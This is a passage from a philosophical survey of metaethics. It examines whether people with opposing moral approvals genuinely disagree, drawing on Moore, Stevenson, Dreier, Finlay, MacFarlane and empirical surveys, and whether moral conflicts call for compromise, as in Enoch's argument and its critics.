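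Rawls removed differences of power by imagining that people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. The managers couldn't hold out for the going rate if they didn't know whether they were managers or machinists. But this gives equality a special importance before anybody has agreed to anything, and a manager who doesn't value equality may ask why he should care what he would have chosen in ignorance. An agreement between the real parties avoids this question because he has accepted its terms, though perhaps only because he had the stronger bargaining position.

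### Approving of a procedure

A subjectivist could say that the authority of any such settlement still ultimately comes from approval. If the union and the company choose a judge, they approve of a procedure instead of a wage, and her verdict has authority only because of that approval. This fits Hobbes's claim that an arbitrator's decision becomes the rule by the parties' consent.

However, people can consent to a procedure without much approving of it. The union's members might accept a judge they distrust because their strike fund is empty and they would lose a strike. They prefer her to a failed strike in the way a robbery victim prefers handing over his wallet to being killed.

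The approval may also be gone by the time the judge rules. If the machinists lose, they may wish they had never agreed to a judge, and if only present approval counts, they then have no reason to accept her decision. A subjectivist could appeal to something they still approve of, such as peace or keeping one's word. This is essentially Hobbes's answer, and it will work for most people, but not for someone who would rather have the money than either.

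Approving a procedure may settle what the parties should do without settling whether the result is fair. Even a loser who willingly accepts the verdict may think it wrong, like the friend who wanted music and lost the coin toss. Hobbes too had a way to criticise a verdict that the parties were bound to accept. Although he described an arbitrator's job as "defining what is just", which seems to leave no room for such criticism, he required arbitrators to deal equally with both sides and allowed that a sovereign could commit "iniquity", though not injustice.

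The union and the company might also disagree about the procedure. The union may want a judge who has studied the cost of living, and the company one who knows what local firms pay. They could draw lots to choose between the two, as Hobbes recommended for things that people can neither divide nor share, but they would have to agree to that as well. If they both approve of some procedure, they can start from there, but nothing guarantees that they do.

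Suppose they do agree, and promise to treat the pay report's verdict on fairness as final. That settles the question for them, but the report's author still has to decide what to write. Their promise doesn't help her, just as a referee can't find out whether there was a foul by asking herself what she will decide. A mediator drafting a text for both sides to sign might leave out the word "fair", but the author has to say whether the rise is fair. She could work out the Nash solution and report what each side should expect from bargaining. That would be useful to both of them, but it wouldn't answer their question.

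## Whether people with opposite approvals disagree

A union negotiator can accept an arbitrator's award, work under it for a year and still tell the managers that it was wrong. She and the managers believe they are contradicting each other. G. E. Moore argued that if simple subjectivism is true, both sides are mistaken about this.

The replies to Moore are easiest to compare when applied to the same exchange. The negotiator says, "It would be right to pay the rise," and a manager replies, "No, it wouldn't be right." Both are sincere and accept the same figures for prices, profits and the going rate.

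### Moore's objection

Moore's argument comes from his book *Ethics* (1912), and *The Reading Selection from Ethics*, an abridged version for students, includes it. Applied to the negotiator and the manager, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that to call an act right is only to report that one approves of it.
2. Then the negotiator has said that she approves of paying the rise, and the manager has said that he doesn't.
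3. Both statements can be true, so neither speaker has denied what the other asserted.
4. The same applies to any two people, so no two people ever differ in opinion about whether an act is right.
5. But people sometimes do differ in opinion about whether an act is right.
6. So to call an act right is not only to report that one approves of it.

Moore compared the two speakers to a man who says "I like sugar" and another who answers "I don't like sugar". He thought the fifth step was a plain fact.

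A subjectivist might try to avoid the argument by saying that people report what their society approves of. Two members of one society could then contradict each other, but people from different societies still couldn't. Moore also pointed out that a man may know his society disapproves of an act and still think it right.

The argument is about what people mean. Moore admitted that it left open whether approval and rightness always go together in fact, but he saw little reason to expect them to once we stop thinking that "right" means "approved".

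Stevenson replied that "difference of opinion" is ambiguous. If it includes disagreement in attitude, the fifth step is true but the fourth doesn't follow, because two people can report their attitudes truthfully and still try to change each other's. If it means only disagreement in belief, the fourth step follows, but the fifth is no longer obviously true. People may feel that the negotiator and the manager contradict each other because their attitudes are opposed, or because people in their position usually make conflicting factual claims as well. Stevenson thought ordinary speakers use "right" so vaguely that they have never decided whether such statements are incompatible.

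This is a good reply for Stevenson's own theory, which adds emotive meaning to the report of approval. It helps simple subjectivism less. Stevenson admitted that without emotive meaning, the definition would make the two speakers sound as if they were telling each other about their feelings.

### Whether one act could be both right and wrong

Moore had a related argument. If "right" and "wrong" report the speaker's approval and disapproval, the negotiator speaks truly when she calls paying the rise right, and a manager who disapproves speaks truly when he calls it wrong. Paying the rise would then be both right and wrong, which is impossible.

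Stevenson's answer depends on who is speaking. Suppose that "X is right" means "I now approve of X". The negotiator's approval then makes her statement that paying is right true, but it wouldn't make the same words true if the manager said them, because he would be reporting his own approval. A person could truthfully call the act both right and wrong only if they approved and disapproved of it at once. Dreier illustrates the point with Churchill's remark, "I cannot forecast to you the action of Russia." Anyone explaining what would make this remark true has to talk about Churchill's ability to forecast, not their own.

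Moore also objected that, under subjectivism, an act could be right on Monday and wrong on Friday because somebody had changed her mind. Stevenson accepted that her two statements would be compatible, but thought they seem opposed because the second undoes the influence of the first. If the negotiator talked the manager into favouring the rise on Monday and then condemned it on Friday, he could fairly accuse her of going back on what she said.

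Stevenson's answer shows that simple subjectivism doesn't imply that one act is both right and wrong. But his answer works because, on this view, each speaker uses "right" to report their own approval, which is also why the negotiator and the manager don't contradict each other.

### Accepting that they do not disagree

A simple subjectivist could accept Moore's fourth step and deny the fifth. On this view, the negotiator and the manager approve of different things and can't both get what they want, but neither has said anything the other needs to deny. They think they disagree only because "right" and "not right" sound like opposites.

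Some relativists give a similar answer about disputes between communities. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, discusses Carol Rovane and J. David Velleman, who think that what morality requires depends on a community's system of norms. Such relativists usually claim that different systems are on a par and that they conflict. Sodoma argues that it is hard to hold both claims. If members of two communities really disagree, at least one of them seems to be mistaken, so the systems are not on a par. If they don't disagree, their views seem compatible, so the systems don't conflict.

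Rovane and Velleman reply that views can be incompatible even when the people who hold them don't disagree. Rovane thinks the views stand in no logical relation to each other and so can't be combined. Velleman thinks a practical disagreement remains. Sodoma finds both replies unsatisfactory because Rovane has to revise logic to make hers work and Velleman doesn't develop his.

Accepting Moore's result also makes it harder to explain why disagreement should make people think again. Sodoma repeats an example in which friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out that they owe $43 each while another gets $45. Both should check their sums. Someone who loves liquorice has nothing to check when a friend says it is disgusting. Sodoma thinks that moral disputes, even between communities, give people more reason to reconsider than disputes about liquorice do, though perhaps less than disputes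 about sums. A subjectivist can say that the negotiator should reconsider in case the manager has noticed something about the company that would change her approval. But she already knows all the facts he knows, and his "No" may still seem to her a reason to think again.

### Treating "right" like "here"

Words such as "I", "here" and "yesterday" are indexicals. Their meaning stays the same, but what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. In a 1990 article, Dreier defended a theory, which he now calls indexical relativism, that "right" and "wrong" work similarly. On this theory, a speaker's moral outlook determines which property "right" refers to, just as her location determines which place "here" refers to.

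Indexical relativism differs slightly from the view that Moore attacked. An indexical relativist thinks that the negotiator has talked about wages, not about herself, just as a man who says that it rained yesterday has talked about the weather on a certain date. Suppose that her outlook favours pay that keeps its buying power, and the manager's favours paying the going rate. Then she has said, in effect, that the rise would keep wages level with prices, and he has said that it wouldn't match what other firms pay. Given the figures they both accept, both of them are right.

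The theory is attractive because it explains why people are usually moved by their own moral judgements. If "right" refers to whatever a speaker's outlook favours, somebody who sincerely calls an act right will normally favour it.

But Moore's objection applies here too. If one man says "I live in Colorado" and another says "I don't live in Colorado", they don't disagree. Dreier mentions a partial defence. Two people in different parts of a room can disagree about whether something is "here", because in their conversation "here" refers to an area that includes them both. Similarly, where their outlooks overlap, the union and the company can contradict each other about what is right. The defence doesn't help where their outlooks diverge, and Dreier accepts that some of the problem remains.

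Indexicals are also awkward to report. Dreier imagines phoning his wife to ask where her tax form is. She is sure it isn't where she is, so he concludes that it must be where he is. He can't sum this up by saying, "I think the form is here, but she thinks it is not here." But the negotiator can easily say, "I think it would be right to pay, but he thinks it wouldn't."

### Disagreeing through what a remark conveys

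A defender of this kind of theory can grant that the two statements are consistent and look for the disagreement in the preferences people convey by making them. Gunnar Björnsson and Stephen Finlay defended this approach in 2010 for advice to someone deciding what to do. Finlay's *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement* (2014) extends it to disputes about value in general. He thinks that to say someone ought to do something is roughly to say that doing it is more likely than the alternatives to achieve some end, given certain information. Speakers usually leave the end and the information unstated.

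In one of his examples, a captive called Angie must choose one of two six-chambered revolvers and fire it once at her own head. The left one was loaded with one round and the right one with three. She says, "I ought to use the left one." Bertie, another captive, knows that five people have already fired the left revolver and survived, and that nobody spun the cylinder between shots. The next shot from it will therefore be fatal. He has no time to explain, so he whispers, "You ought to use the right one."

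The left revolver gives Angie the better chance of surviving given what she knows, but the right one does given what Bertie knows. So on Finlay's theory both speak truly, although Bertie clearly seems to disagree with her. Finlay explains this apparent disagreement by what each is trying to do. Both want Angie to live, but their statements, though compatible, convey conflicting preferences about which revolver she should use.

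The words themselves don't produce the disagreement. In another version of the story, Angie uses the left revolver and survives with a severe head injury. A detective who has learned everything Bertie knew visits her in hospital and tells her she was right, because the left revolver was the sensible choice given what she knew. The detective agrees with Angie while knowing the left revolver was the worse choice. She is trying to comfort Angie, so it makes sense to go by Angie's information.

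The explanation also accounts for why Bertie seems to disagree with Angie but she doesn't seem to disagree with him. Finlay suggests this is because her preference was provisional. She wanted to use the left revolver only as long as nobody knew better, so her preference gives way to his.

The negotiator and the manager have the same information but different ends. Finlay discusses a case like this, in which Frank is felling a tree towards his neighbour's house to avenge his poisoned dog. Dora tells him that he ought to stop, and he replies that he ought to carry on. Both may be right about what would serve the ends they have in mind, but they convey preferences that can't both be satisfied. On this account, the negotiator and the manager disagree in the same way about whether to pay the rise. This is Stevenson's disagreement in attitude, but Finlay explains it by ordinary expectations about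 why people speak, without appealing to emotive meaning.

Finlay also argues that his account handles Angie's case better than Gibbard's view that "ought" judgements express plans for someone's situation. Angie plans to use the left revolver given only her own information, while Bertie plans to use the right one if he is in her position but has his information. A prudent person could have both plans, so they don't conflict. According to Finlay, Gibbard replied in conversation that people with unequal information don't genuinely disagree in such cases.

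The manager may also say, "What you said isn't true," which is a difficulty for Finlay. If the negotiator's statement is only about what would keep up buying power, it is true, and the manager knows it. Finlay points out that people can disagree without directly contradicting each other. For example, if someone suggests going stargazing at eight, a friend can disagree by mentioning that daylight saving time started today. But the friend implies that the suggestion was wrong, because it won't be dark by eight. The manager's remark about the going rate doesn't imply that the negotiator was wrong about buying power. Finlay's article sets aside how people judge such claims to be true or false, so this part of Moore's objection remains.

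### Arguing over how to use a word

Suppose two members of a school board argue over whether chess is a sport. They know the same things about chess, but one uses "sport" for any organised competition and the other only for physical ones. Both may be right, given how each uses the word. They still have something to argue about, because the school pays for sports and the chess club needs money.

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers seem to be talking about chess, but each is also pressing for a way of using the word "sport". Stevenson had described something similar, in *Ethics and Language* and elsewhere, in arguments about what "true" culture is. Plunkett and Sundell suggest that many moral disputes work this way too. On their account, the negotiator uses "right" for pay that keeps its buying power, the manager uses it for the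 going rate, and each wants the other to switch. Which use they settle on matters to both because people who call something right usually go on to demand it.

Sodoma recommends this account to relativists who would otherwise have to say that moral disputes between communities are not real disagreements, or that nobody in them is ever at fault. She thinks it gives a more nuanced explanation of when such disputes should make people reconsider. For example, one of the board members may come to think that his use of "sport" serves the school badly, even if neither has said anything false about chess.

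The negotiator and the manager would probably deny that they are arguing about a word, but this is a weak objection because people often follow patterns in conversation that they couldn't describe. A more serious problem is that how people *should* use "right" is itself an evaluative question. If "should" also varies with the speaker's outlook, the two may agree that her use is better by her standards and his by his own, so their disagreement must be about something else. If "should" doesn't vary, it is unclear why "right" does. A subjectivist could say that the two have incompatible preferences about how everyone should use the word, but the account then relies on disagreement in attitude, as Stevenson's and Finlay's do.

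### One claim, true for one person and false for another

In 2004, Max Kölbel offered a different kind of relativism, which he called genuine relativism. On this view, the negotiator accepts the same proposition that the manager rejects. The proposition is true relative to her moral perspective and false relative to his.

Relativists of this kind distinguish between a claim being true relative to someone's perspective and that person believing it. If the negotiator hasn't noticed what her own principles imply about overtime, a claim about overtime could be true relative to her perspective without her believing it.

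John MacFarlane makes the idea less strange by comparing it with the way a claim's truth can change over time. The claim that the United States has a black president was true in 2009, when Dreier was writing, but false in Dolley Madison's day. On one natural view, this is a single claim whose truth depends on the time. MacFarlane thinks the claim that apples are delicious might similarly be true by one standard of taste and false by another. For him, the relevant standard is that of whoever is assessing the claim, who need not be the speaker. Kölbel applied relativism to morality, but MacFarlane, Dreier notes, was more interested in taste and in claims about what might be the case.

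On MacFarlane's view, the manager in the pay dispute assesses the negotiator's statement by his own standard and correctly calls it false, while she assesses it by hers and correctly calls it true. This explains why he says "That's not true", which Finlay's account has trouble explaining. The view also seems to allow faultless disagreement, in which two people disagree and neither has made a mistake.

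Crispin Wright formulated an argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Suppose that the negotiator accepts a claim, the manager rejects it, and neither is mistaken. If the claim is true, the manager is mistaken, and if it is false, the negotiator is, so one of them must be mistaken. A relativist can reply that the claim is true or false only relative to a standard, not simply true or false as the argument assumes. But the negotiator can run the argument using her own standard and conclude that the manager is mistaken, and he can use his to conclude that she is. So although the relativist calls their disagreement faultless, neither of them can easily call it that while still taking part in it.

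Two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. MacFarlane's example is the proposition that Joe is sitting, understood as one whose truth varies with time. If one person accepts it at two o'clock and another rejects it at three, they needn't disagree, because Joe may have stood up. Kölbel tried to explain why moral disputes are different. He said that people ought not to believe what is false relative to their own perspective, so the negotiator couldn't accept the manager's claim without changing her mind. Ragnar Francén objected that the two might still agree about everything. Both could accept, for instance, that paying is right relative to her perspective and not right relative to his.

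MacFarlane's own account therefore adds a condition. Two people disagree only if one accepts a proposition that the other rejects, and the acceptance and rejection can't both be accurate as assessed from a single context. In Joe's case both can be accurate, because we judge each by the time at which it was made. In a dispute about apples, an assessor applies her own standard of taste to both sides, so at most one can be accurate.

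### Dreier's new problem of disagreement

Expressivists and genuine relativists both claim they can explain disagreement better than indexical relativists can. Dreier argues that neither can do so until somebody explains what disagreement is.

He first compares the formal machinery of the three theories. An indexical relativist matches each moral sentence with a rule that gives a factual claim once we specify a moral outlook. A genuine relativist matches it with a set of possible worlds, each paired with a perspective, and we can rewrite this set as the same kind of rule. We can also rewrite Gibbard's pairs of worlds and hyperplans this way, with a complete plan in place of the outlook. The terms differ, but the three theories are nearly the same mathematically. If two of them explain disagreement and the third doesn't, the difference must come from how philosophers use the machinery.

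This approach can also produce a contradiction where nobody disagrees. In an example Dreier adapts from Andy Egan, Egan is in Canberra and says that Sydney is nearby, while somebody in Boston says that it isn't. We could treat "Sydney is nearby" as one proposition that is true relative to some places and false relative to others, and assess every use of it from our own location. Egan's acceptance and the other person's rejection would then never both be accurate, so MacFarlane's definition would count them as disagreeing, although they obviously don't.

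MacFarlane can reply that people don't assess claims about what is nearby in this way. With claims about taste, he says, a listener may challenge an assertion if she has good grounds to think it inaccurate by her own standard, and the speaker can answer by showing that it is accurate by his.

Dreier responds with a game that follows these rules. Players may say "It is throbby in here" when they have a headache. One player says it, and the other, who has no headache, challenges the statement because it is inaccurate from her perspective. The first puts his head in his hands and gropes for a painkiller, which shows that the statement was accurate from his perspective. Both have followed the rules, but they don't disagree in any intelligible sense, because they both know that one of them has a headache and the other doesn't.

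This game is pointless, but a pointless argument can still be a disagreement. Two people could argue about what would have happened if Al Gore had become president in 2001, with no hope of convincing each other, and we could still understand them as disagreeing. Dreier concludes that a game of challenge and response counts as a dispute only if the players express states of mind that can disagree with one another. Relativists still have to explain why moral outlooks can do this when headaches can't.

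MacFarlane suggests that challenges make people uncomfortable, and that they bring their attitudes closer together to remove the discomfort. Dreier thinks this explanation is backwards. If one person finds roller coasters fun and another doesn't, the second will feel challenged only if she already takes the first to disagree with her.

Expressivists face the same problem. To explain what it is to think that either of two acts is permissible, they need the idea of disagreeing with a plan, as the example of Ana's wedding invitation showed.

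Perhaps states of mind disagree when they lead people to act against each other. Paul Horwich suggests that even ordinary beliefs conflict for this reason. If the union thinks a strike would raise pay and a machinist thinks it wouldn't, they may end up on opposite sides of a vote although both want more pay. Dreier rejects this as a general test, partly because of a case in which two people with headaches each want the last painkiller.

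### Preferences that one person could not combine

Dreier ends with a tentative proposal based on preferences. A person can keep conflicting desires. She may long to speak before a large audience and also be terrified of it. But if her preferences conflict, she has to revise them. Suppose she prefers taking the last dumpling to leaving it, and prefers being polite to being rude, and then realises that taking it would be rude. If she prefers politeness to the dumpling overall, she can't go on preferring to take it, much as she can't keep two beliefs once she discovers that they are inconsistent.

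If moral statements express preferences, or some other attitude closely related to choice, two people might disagree when neither could add the other's attitude to their own without becoming incoherent. Plunkett and Sundell use a similar test, which Sodoma adopts as her definition of disagreement. As expected, the negotiator and the manager disagree by this test, because she prefers that the company pay the rise, he prefers that it doesn't, and nobody could coherently have both preferences. The "throbby" game doesn't count as disagreement, since headaches aren't preferences.

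The proposal may help with permission too. Someone who is indifferent between two brands of cola has a settled attitude, unlike someone who hasn't decided whether she wants cola or water. An expressivist could say that a person who thinks either act is permissible is indifferent in this way. Dreier admits he can't fully explain why preferences have to be coherent when desires don't, though he suspects it is because preferences are closely related to choices.

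The test still depends on how we describe what people prefer. Each of the two families who want the same flat might think, "I prefer that we get it." In those words, they have the same preference. If we use their names, one prefers that the Lees get the flat and the other prefers that the Shahs do, and no one could coherently hold both preferences. The families don't seem to disagree, so we need a reason to describe their preferences in the first way and those of the union and the company in the second. It isn't clear that we can find one in the preferences alone.

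If the proposal works, however, it also helps the indexical relativist. She can say that the negotiator and the manager make consistent statements, but that neither could sincerely make the other's statement without changing their attitude. Moore's objection would then be no reason to prefer expressivism to her theory.

Dreier takes seriously the reply that we all recognise disagreement when we see it and don't need a definition, but thinks it is risky. Perhaps people recognise moral disputes as disagreements because they already understand moral sentences as stating real propositions, and understand remarks about headaches as expressing something about the speaker. If so, a theory that begins with attitudes has its explanation backwards, and a realist could better explain the manager's "No".

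### Asking people who is mistaken

Moore relied on his own sense that people really differ in opinion. Psychologists and philosophers have since surveyed other people, usually by describing a disagreement and asking whether someone in it must be mistaken.

Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave American students statements about facts, morals, conventions and tastes. The students said what they thought and then learned that somebody else disagreed. They then judged whether the other person was mistaken, they were mistaken themselves, or neither had to be mistaken. The students treated moral claims as more objective than claims about convention or taste, but they treated some moral claims as much more objective than others. For example, they were far more likely to think someone was mistaken about robbing a bank than about abortion.

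Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) varied who was disagreeing. In one story, a man stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. One judge of this act was always a fellow student, and the other was a second student, a member of an isolated tribe or an extraterrestrial with very different values. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that at least one judge must be wrong. They tended to agree when both judges were students, but agreed less as the second judge's culture became more remote.

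Moore could explain this by saying that people find it hard to tell what an extraterrestrial means by "wrong". But Khoo and Knobe (2018) found that participants often said that two such speakers disagreed while declining to say that at least one must be incorrect. If people can recognise a disagreement without thinking that someone must be incorrect, the feeling that the negotiator and the manager disagree gives Moore weaker evidence that they contradict each other. The finding fits Stevenson's and Finlay's accounts well, but it also fits MacFarlane's.

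Pölzler and Wright (2020) tried to clarify the questions by explaining the possible answers and checking that participants understood them. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many said that moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's.

These results count against the claim that everybody assumes morality is objective, but it is harder to draw conclusions from them about what moral words mean. A participant who says that neither judge has to be mistaken may mean that both have done their best, or that nobody can know who is right. People can also use a word correctly while having a false theory about it. Most English speakers use "the" correctly but would struggle to explain it. How people talk in an argument may be better evidence than what they say about morality in a questionnaire. The manager might tell a researcher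 that fairness is a matter of opinion, then go back to the negotiating table and insist that the union is wrong.

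## Whether conflicts of approval call for compromise

Most people would toss a coin to choose between two restaurants, but not to decide whether to torture a dog. Enoch, a realist, thinks this difference counts against both subjectivism and expressivism. He asks how people with opposite approvals ought to treat each other when they have to act together, whereas Moore had asked whether they contradict each other. Showing that they disagree in some sense is therefore not enough to answer Enoch.

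### Enoch's argument

Enoch set out the argument in *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) and again in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He starts with two friends who want to spend the afternoon together, but one would like to see a film and the other would rather play tennis. Enoch thinks they should toss a coin, take turns, or do something else that counts both preferences equally. A friend who insisted on the film would be treating his preference as more important just because it was his. Enoch calls the principle behind this verdict Impartiality: when a conflict comes from mere preferences, the parties should step back from them and accept an impartial solution, and it is wrong for either to stand firm.

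Conflicts over facts seem different from conflicts of approval. Suppose two people have to defuse a bomb. One has good reason to think they must cut the red wire, and she is right. The other thinks they must cut the blue one. The first person shouldn't agree to decide by tossing a coin.

Now suppose that two people have to agree on how to run an experiment on animals. In the version that Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch’s Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, describe, one method causes serious suffering and the other costs slightly more but causes none. One experimenter thinks the suffering matters morally and the other thinks it doesn't. Enoch's own example involves pain to dogs, and he thinks that the person who objects to the pain may insist on avoiding it. The argument then runs as follows:

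1. When people have to act together and only their preferences conflict, they should accept an impartial solution.
2. Suppose that moral judgements only report preferences, like a preference for tennis over films.
3. Then a conflict over whether to hurt dogs is only a conflict of preferences.
4. So the person who objects to hurting them should accept an impartial solution, such as a coin toss.
5. But she may refuse.
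6. So moral judgements do not only report preferences.

The claim that she may refuse is modest. Sinclair (2014) points out in *On Standing One's Ground* that Enoch needs only the claim that somebody may stand firm in some moral conflicts. Enoch also restricts the argument to conflicts in which the mere fact that someone disagrees with her does not undermine her reasons for her view, and in which standing firm does not have seriously bad consequences.

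Enoch's principle about preferences has exceptions too. He admits that it may fail in more preference conflicts than it holds in, and that he can't say in general where it holds. He claims only that it holds in a significant and roughly recognisable class of cases. *Robust realism* (2026), a university handout on the argument, points out that a subjectivist can try to show that moral conflicts are among the exceptions.

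If the argument works, it also refutes the common idea that theories about the nature of morality are neutral on moral questions. *How Objectivity Matters* counts such a theory as neutral if adding it to our moral views never commits us to a new moral view. Simple subjectivism would fail this test. Someone could accept Impartiality without thinking it applied to cruelty, but if she then adopted simple subjectivism, she would be committed to the view that she ought to toss a coin over the dogs.

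### Extending it to other theories

Enoch calls his first target Caricaturized Subjectivism and concedes that nobody holds it. He extends the argument to response-dependence theories, which hold that moral facts depend on how people respond to things, or would respond in suitable conditions. Idealising subjectivism becomes a theory of this kind if we apply it to right and wrong. Its defenders can say that moral approval is a special attitude, unlike a taste for tennis, so Impartiality doesn't apply to it. Enoch finds this ad hoc. Everyone agrees that people should handle conflicts of moral approval differently from conflicts of taste, and calling moral approval special doesn't explain why. A realist can explain the difference by saying there is a fact about whether hurting dogs is wrong, just as there is about which wire to cut.

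Enoch argues that even for expressivists, who don't say that approval makes anything right, feelings ultimately explain why certain moral claims are true. If one experimenter's feelings explain why hurting dogs is wrong, and her colleague's feelings matter as much as hers, she seems to have no right to insist that they not hurt the dogs.

This extension is the weakest part of the argument. Sinclair replies that an expressivist might explain either why we *call* cruelty wrong or why it *is* wrong, and that Enoch conflates the two. Our feelings explain only the first. Blackburn says cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims, and for him this is itself a moral claim. Sepielli, in *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book, similarly argues that an expressivist can explain why disapproval is the proper response by pointing to something other than feelings, such as the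 dog's pain.

The example of the dogs doesn't strengthen the old realist suspicion that expressivists aren't entitled to talk like this. In another review, *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, Faraci (2012) complains that at this point Enoch does little more than insist that expressivists like Blackburn can't do what they think they can.

### Watches, stars and shared plans

Several of Enoch's critics deny that preference conflicts generally call for compromise. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, imagine that you have two watches and want to keep both, while I have none and want both, and you don't owe me one. If I want you to eat dog food and you want to eat Brussels sprouts, you needn't mix dog food in with the sprouts. And if I would like more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us has to become indifferent between the two skies.

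Enoch could limit Impartiality to cases where people need to coordinate, as the two friends do. Manne and Sobel agree that compromise is usually right in these cases, but think they are a small part of preference conflicts. So even if moral conflicts differ from these cases, it doesn't follow that they are more like factual conflicts than like preference conflicts in general. The owner of the watches also stands firm, even though her dispute is a preference conflict.

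Alternatively, Enoch could say that there is always some pressure to compromise, but that other considerations often outweigh it. He told Manne and Sobel that this was closer to his view. This is plausible for the watches, since my wanting one might count for a little and your owning them for much more. In the case of the stars, it is hard to see any pressure to compromise, or what would outweigh it. But nobody can change the number of stars, so Enoch could fairly say that he didn't have this sort of conflict in mind. The watches are a harder case for him, because somebody has to end up with them.

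Manne and Sobel also suspect that the friends ought to compromise because they need each other, not because their preferences conflict. If both insist, they won't spend the afternoon together. Enoch tries to rule this out by imagining that one friend can dictate the plan, or that the other is too forgetful to resent it. But ordering a friend about is objectionable in itself, and so is taking advantage of his bad memory.

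Manne and Sobel make the comparison fairer by describing a moral dispute in which the two sides need to cooperate. Two people can save a child only if they agree on a method. Either method would work, but each person thinks their own is slightly better morally. If they have argued and failed to agree, they should obviously toss a coin.

Manne and Sobel also try to make preferences more like the beliefs in Enoch's examples. The woman who wants to cut the red wire is right and has better evidence than her partner. A preference can't be true, but it can be better informed than another. Suppose one friend knows exactly what he will get from the tennis, and the other wants to see the film only because she has confused it with a different one. A coin toss then seems less necessary. Enoch answered in conversation that if one belief is correct, the opposing belief must be incorrect, whereas one person's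 well-informed preference doesn't mean that anything is wrong with the other's. Manne and Sobel reply that Enoch himself needs one belief to be *better* justified than its rival, so they may compare this with one preference being better informed than another.

The bomb case also differs from the dog case in that both people want to survive, so the woman who insists on the red wire gives her partner what he wants. The experimenter who insists on the painless method doesn't do this for a colleague who wants the cheaper one. Enoch might say that both experimenters want to do what is right, and that she is helping her colleague to do it. Perhaps so, but if her colleague cared only about the money, she could still refuse to hurt the dogs, and her refusal wouldn't serve any shared aim.

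### Importance instead of moral content

Manne and Sobel offer another explanation of why people may refuse to compromise over cruelty. On their principle, people may stand firm when it is particularly important that they get their way, whether the disagreement is about morality, facts or preferences. A conflict over cruelty to dogs is important, but one over an afternoon's entertainment usually isn't. To test the principle, they construct pairs of conflicts that are about equally important, only one of which is moral.

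In one pair of cases, Manne and Sobel compare Enoch's two friends with two people who plan to spend an afternoon volunteering. One thinks they should help an amateur film society, and the other thinks they should help teach tennis to troubled teenagers. They agree about all the facts, and neither expects to enjoy one activity more than the other. They disagree only about which is morally more valuable. Manne and Sobel think it would be as unreasonable for either volunteer to insist on their own choice as it would be for Enoch's friends to do so over the film and the tennis match.

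In another case, a friend suggests spending the afternoon torturing a dog. He agrees that this would be seriously wrong, and that is why he wants to do it. You and he have no moral disagreement, but you may still refuse. Enoch has to allow that such a person is possible, because he thinks somebody can judge an act wrong without being moved to avoid it.

One pair of cases concerns a married couple, Jack and Jill, who eat dinner together and have so far kept to a vegetarian diet. Jack wants to add shrimp. In one version, Jill thinks eating shrimp is morally fine but finds it disgusting. In the other, she finds it delicious but thinks eating it is wrong. In both versions, her preference against shrimp is as strong as Jack's preference for it. Manne and Sobel think Jill may stand firm in both versions and Jack may in neither, because they think it is quite important for people to be able to refuse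 a food and much less important that they get to eat whatever they like. Neither the strength of the preferences nor the moral content of the dispute can explain why Jill may insist in both versions.

However, Jill might insist on different things in the two versions. If she only finds shrimp disgusting, she has no complaint when Jack orders them at lunch without her, but if she thinks eating them is wrong, she does, whether or not she is entitled to stop him. So moral content may affect what a person's demands cover, even if importance determines whether she may stand firm about dinner.

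Enoch thinks importance can't explain every case. He gives the example of a town whose only two doctors are both grieving and would rather not work. They should share the shifts, although the time off matters a great deal to each of them. Manne and Sobel reply that treating the patients matters even more. If the two were hospital clowns, both could perhaps stay at home. Enoch also says that he is entitled to hold importance fixed and see whether moral conflicts still differ from preference conflicts. Manne and Sobel accept this, but they point out that he uses an example involving a bomb to show that people may stand firm about facts. Someone who refused to give way over a trivial fact, such as which of two routes is a minute shorter, might be tiresome even if she knew the answer.

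This defence works less well for simple subjectivists than for other opponents of realism. The man who wants to torture the dog may care about it as much as you care about stopping him. To say that stopping him is more important, you need a kind of importance that goes beyond how much each of you cares. Manne and Sobel admit that a crude subjectivism may have no room for this. They leave open whether more sophisticated theories do, and say only that Enoch hasn't shown that they don't.

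### Being impartial without tossing a coin

A subjectivist could instead accept that people should be impartial in all these conflicts but deny that impartiality requires giving each side's preference equal weight. Sepielli points out that the dog is also a party to the dispute. The would-be torturer has a fairly weak interest in getting his way, and the dog has an extremely strong interest in not being tortured, so someone who counted everybody's interests equally would side with the dog.

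Enoch has objected that a similar proposal gives the torturer's wish some weight, when it should have none. Sepielli answers that impartiality requires that everyone matter, but not that every preference does. We might think a taste for cruelty is too offensive to count. His proposal explains the case of the dog well, but some moral conflicts have no such third party. Two sisters may disagree about whether to keep a promise to their dead father when keeping it would benefit nobody alive.

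Another defence appeals to people's motives. Suppose someone ultimately wants there to be less suffering, whoever the sufferer is. When she protects the dog, her reason is that it would suffer, not that she wants it protected. Her desire explains why she treats the suffering as a reason, but she isn't claiming any special weight for herself. The friend who insists on the film usually is claiming special weight, because he wants to see it for his own enjoyment. A subjectivist can therefore separate Enoch's two cases without calling moral desires special, by distinguishing desires that favour a particular person from desires that don't. The subjectivist can then say that someone who acts on the second kind is impartial even if she refuses to compromise.

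This is a good account of impartiality, but it doesn't fully explain when people may stand firm. Both volunteers have impartial motives, but they should still toss a coin. Impartial motives can also be terrible, as when a fanatic wants everybody, including himself, to suffer. The subjectivist can add that an impartial person must care about others' wellbeing. A realist will then ask why wellbeing matters more than suffering, and the subjectivist will have to appeal to her own desires. Anyone who finds that answer unsatisfying probably already had doubts about subjectivism before considering the example of the dogs.

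### How an expressivist can defend standing firm

Björnsson and Francén Olinder reply to the charge that non-realists have only ad hoc grounds for treating moral attitudes as special. They suggest that to think an act right is to think that it already takes proper account of what everyone involved wants. The experimenter who judges that she and her colleague must use the painless method has already considered his wish to save money. If she then weighed her judgement against his wish, she would be counting his wish twice.

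They think that expressivists can accept this, because moral attitudes plausibly serve to help people cooperate. This includes guiding people when their preferences clash, which an attitude can't do if people treat it as just another preference. The same function explains why people approve of compromise when their preferences about films and tennis clash. Relativists can adapt the explanation by treating moral judgements as claims about standards for cooperation that the speaker endorses.

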